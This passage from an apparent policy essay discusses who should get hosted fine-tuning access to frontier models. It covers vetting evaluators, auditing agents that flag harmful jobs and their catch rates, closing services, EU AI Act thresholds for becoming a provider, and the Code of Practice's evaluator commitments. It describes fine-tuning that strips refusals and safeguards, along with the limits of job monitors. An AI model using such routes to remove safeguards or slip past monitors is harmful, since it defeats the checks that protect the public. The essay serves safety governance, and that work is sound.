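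That rating is probably too severe for hosted fine-tuning alone. The same category also includes editing weights directly and removing safety controls, which customers of an ordinary fine-tuning API cannot do. Hurel and colleagues describe their ratings as indicative and expect to revise them.

They recommend running fine-tuning in an isolated environment, vetting users, logging their sessions, requiring hardware security keys and making login credentials expire automatically. The leak of Meta's LLaMA shows why such precautions matter. In February 2023 Meta gave the model to approved researchers, and the full weights ended up on BitTorrent. Hosted fine-tuning avoids this kind of leak because researchers never receive the weights.

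Vetting doesn't prevent account theft. Hurel and colleagues cite a case from August 2025 in which attackers stole login tokens from a chatbot made by Salesloft and used them to take data from Salesforce customers. A criminal who stole a vetted evaluator's account could get unscreened fine-tuning, which is more than a public service would offer.

For ordinary business customers, vetting makes the host's other checks more useful. Suppose vetted firms order 500 fine-tuning jobs a year, nearly all harmless. Egler and colleagues' auditing agent, with all its tools and a 5% false-alarm rate, would wrongly flag about 25 jobs, few enough for a person to review. It would also catch about 60% of attacks, and good identity checks would stop most of the attackers it caught from returning under another name.

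Flagging fine-tuning jobs that look harmful works badly for safety evaluators, because their jobs are supposed to look harmful and an alarm gives the host no new information. For these users, the host has to rely on checking who they are and how well they protect their accounts, and on limiting what they can take out of the isolated environment.

Someone also has to decide who qualifies. Bucknall and Trager suggest that a board independent of the company's own research could weigh each project's benefits and risks, or that an outside organisation could act as an intermediary. Independence matters because a company that chooses its own testers has a reason to avoid the most critical ones. Bucknall and Trager admit that it is hard to set fair criteria, or even to agree on what counts as research.

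Existing schemes are patchy. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026, gives vetted security researchers more permissive models but covers only cybersecurity. Hurel and colleagues found that companies still mostly decide on access case by case. Even applicants with good security may not get access. In 2026, Anthropic restricted its Mythos models to selected partners, choosing organisations whose software would cause catastrophic harm if attackers broke into it. This is sensible for strengthening defences, but it excludes most people who study AI safety.

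Companies may eventually build safer fine-tuning services for their own staff. Many employees need to train models, and any of them could be a spy or lose a password to a hacker. As models become more dangerous, companies have more reason to want a fine-tuning API that leaks few secrets and resists misuse, even by an attacker logged in as an employee. Once a company has built one, letting in outside researchers would cost little extra. If there were only one outside researcher for every five employees with access, the total risk might hardly rise.

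This account of the incentives is plausible, but companies could respond in other ways, such as letting fewer employees train models. An internal service also has a limited number of known users, whom the company can interview, supervise and dismiss. So even if it worked well, that would support vetted access much more strongly than selling fine-tuning to the public.

#### Nobody

Withdrawing a fine-tuning service is the surest way to stop attacks through it, and OpenAI is already winding its service down. Ending fine-tuning for GPT-4.1 probably prevents very little misuse, because open-weight models have long been more capable than it.

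A company can close its public service and still let researchers fine-tune, but providing that access may then cost more. Bucknall and Trager suggested that a research API could share its underlying systems with the commercial one. If the commercial service closes, the company has to maintain those systems only for researchers, a small group that brings in little money, unless its own staff also use them.

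Withdrawing fine-tuning entirely therefore seems excessive. A company could sell screened fine-tuning on models that give attackers no advantage over open-weight ones, and let only vetted users fine-tune its strongest models. Most customers would keep a useful product and researchers could test the models that matter most, but the company would have to repeat the comparison with open-weight models regularly.

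### When a customer becomes a provider under EU law

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", normally the company that develops a model and puts it on the market. The European Commission (2025) issued guidelines in July 2025 that explain when someone who modifies a model also becomes a provider.

The modification has to significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The main indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original model's training computation can use a fixed threshold instead. For models with systemic risk, the most capable class, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations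 (basic arithmetic steps).

Removing refusals takes far less. A common rule of thumb puts the computation for training at

6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens.

In 2023, 20 cents bought a fine-tuning job of 25,000 tokens from OpenAI. On a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, a job of that size would need 6 × 10¹² × 25,000 = 1.5 × 10¹⁷ operations. A customer would have to run about 22 million such jobs to reach the threshold of about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

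Gomes calls this a "regulatory blind spot". He is right about the computation, but the legal test is broader. Someone could argue that removing a model's refusals significantly changes its systemic risk, however little training that takes. The European Commission seems unlikely to take that view at present, since its *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional cases, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original computation. But the Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

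A lower threshold would do little to stop criminals. According to the same FAQ, someone who becomes a provider by modifying a model has to document only the changes and the new training data. Criminals would ignore this duty, and thousands of honest customers would have to comply with it.

It makes more sense to hold the host responsible. Under the guidelines, the provider of a model with systemic risk has to keep assessing and reducing that risk for as long as the model is in use, and it can't escape the systemic-risk classification by pointing to its safeguards. It seems obvious that the assessment should include a fine-tuning service that lets customers remove those safeguards.

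The guidelines do not make it entirely clear who counts as the modifier in hosted fine-tuning, where the customer orders the training and the provider carries it out. Further training by the provider, or on its behalf, counts as part of the original model's lifecycle, and Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the one-third threshold applies only to downstream companies. The most natural reading is that the customer is the modifier, but the provider still controls the machines, the screening and the finished model.

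#### What changed in 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce general-purpose model providers' duties, including with fines. Another law, the Digital Omnibus, amended the AI Act that summer. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes later deadlines for high-risk systems among the changes, but no new rule on modified models.

One of the amendments bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and gives providers until 2 December 2026 to comply. The ban covers systems made for this purpose, systems offered without reasonable measures to prevent it, and deployers who use a system to make such material. According to Mayer Brown, the ban applies regardless of how much computation anyone used. It could therefore apply to a company that uses little computation to fine-tune the safeguards out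 of an image generator and sells the result for making such material.

### What the EU code promises evaluators

Providers can show that they comply with the Act by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Hurel and colleagues report that its signatories commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". Where appropriate, this includes access to the version of a model with the fewest safeguards, such as one without refusal training. Companies must also consider the security risks of sharing such a version and protect it accordingly.

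The code doesn't define appropriate access in detail. It refers to best practice, the state of the art and still more innovative methods, and Charnock and colleagues match these to their three levels of access. They read the code as requiring signatories to provide at least the first level, which includes model versions without refusal training. Unfiltered fine-tuning belongs to the second level, so a company might satisfy the code without offering it for every model. Charnock and colleagues accept that others may interpret the code differently.

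As they describe it, the code explicitly requires companies to share the least protected versions of a model for outside monitoring after its release. They infer that companies should also share these versions for full risk assessments before release, because the costs and security risks are about the same.

Outside evaluators' access has varied. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, said publicly that OpenAI had given it "railfree" access to GPT-5.6 Sol before release. Such access lets evaluators see what a model does without its usual safeguards, but they need to fine-tune it to find out whether a customer could remove those safeguards.
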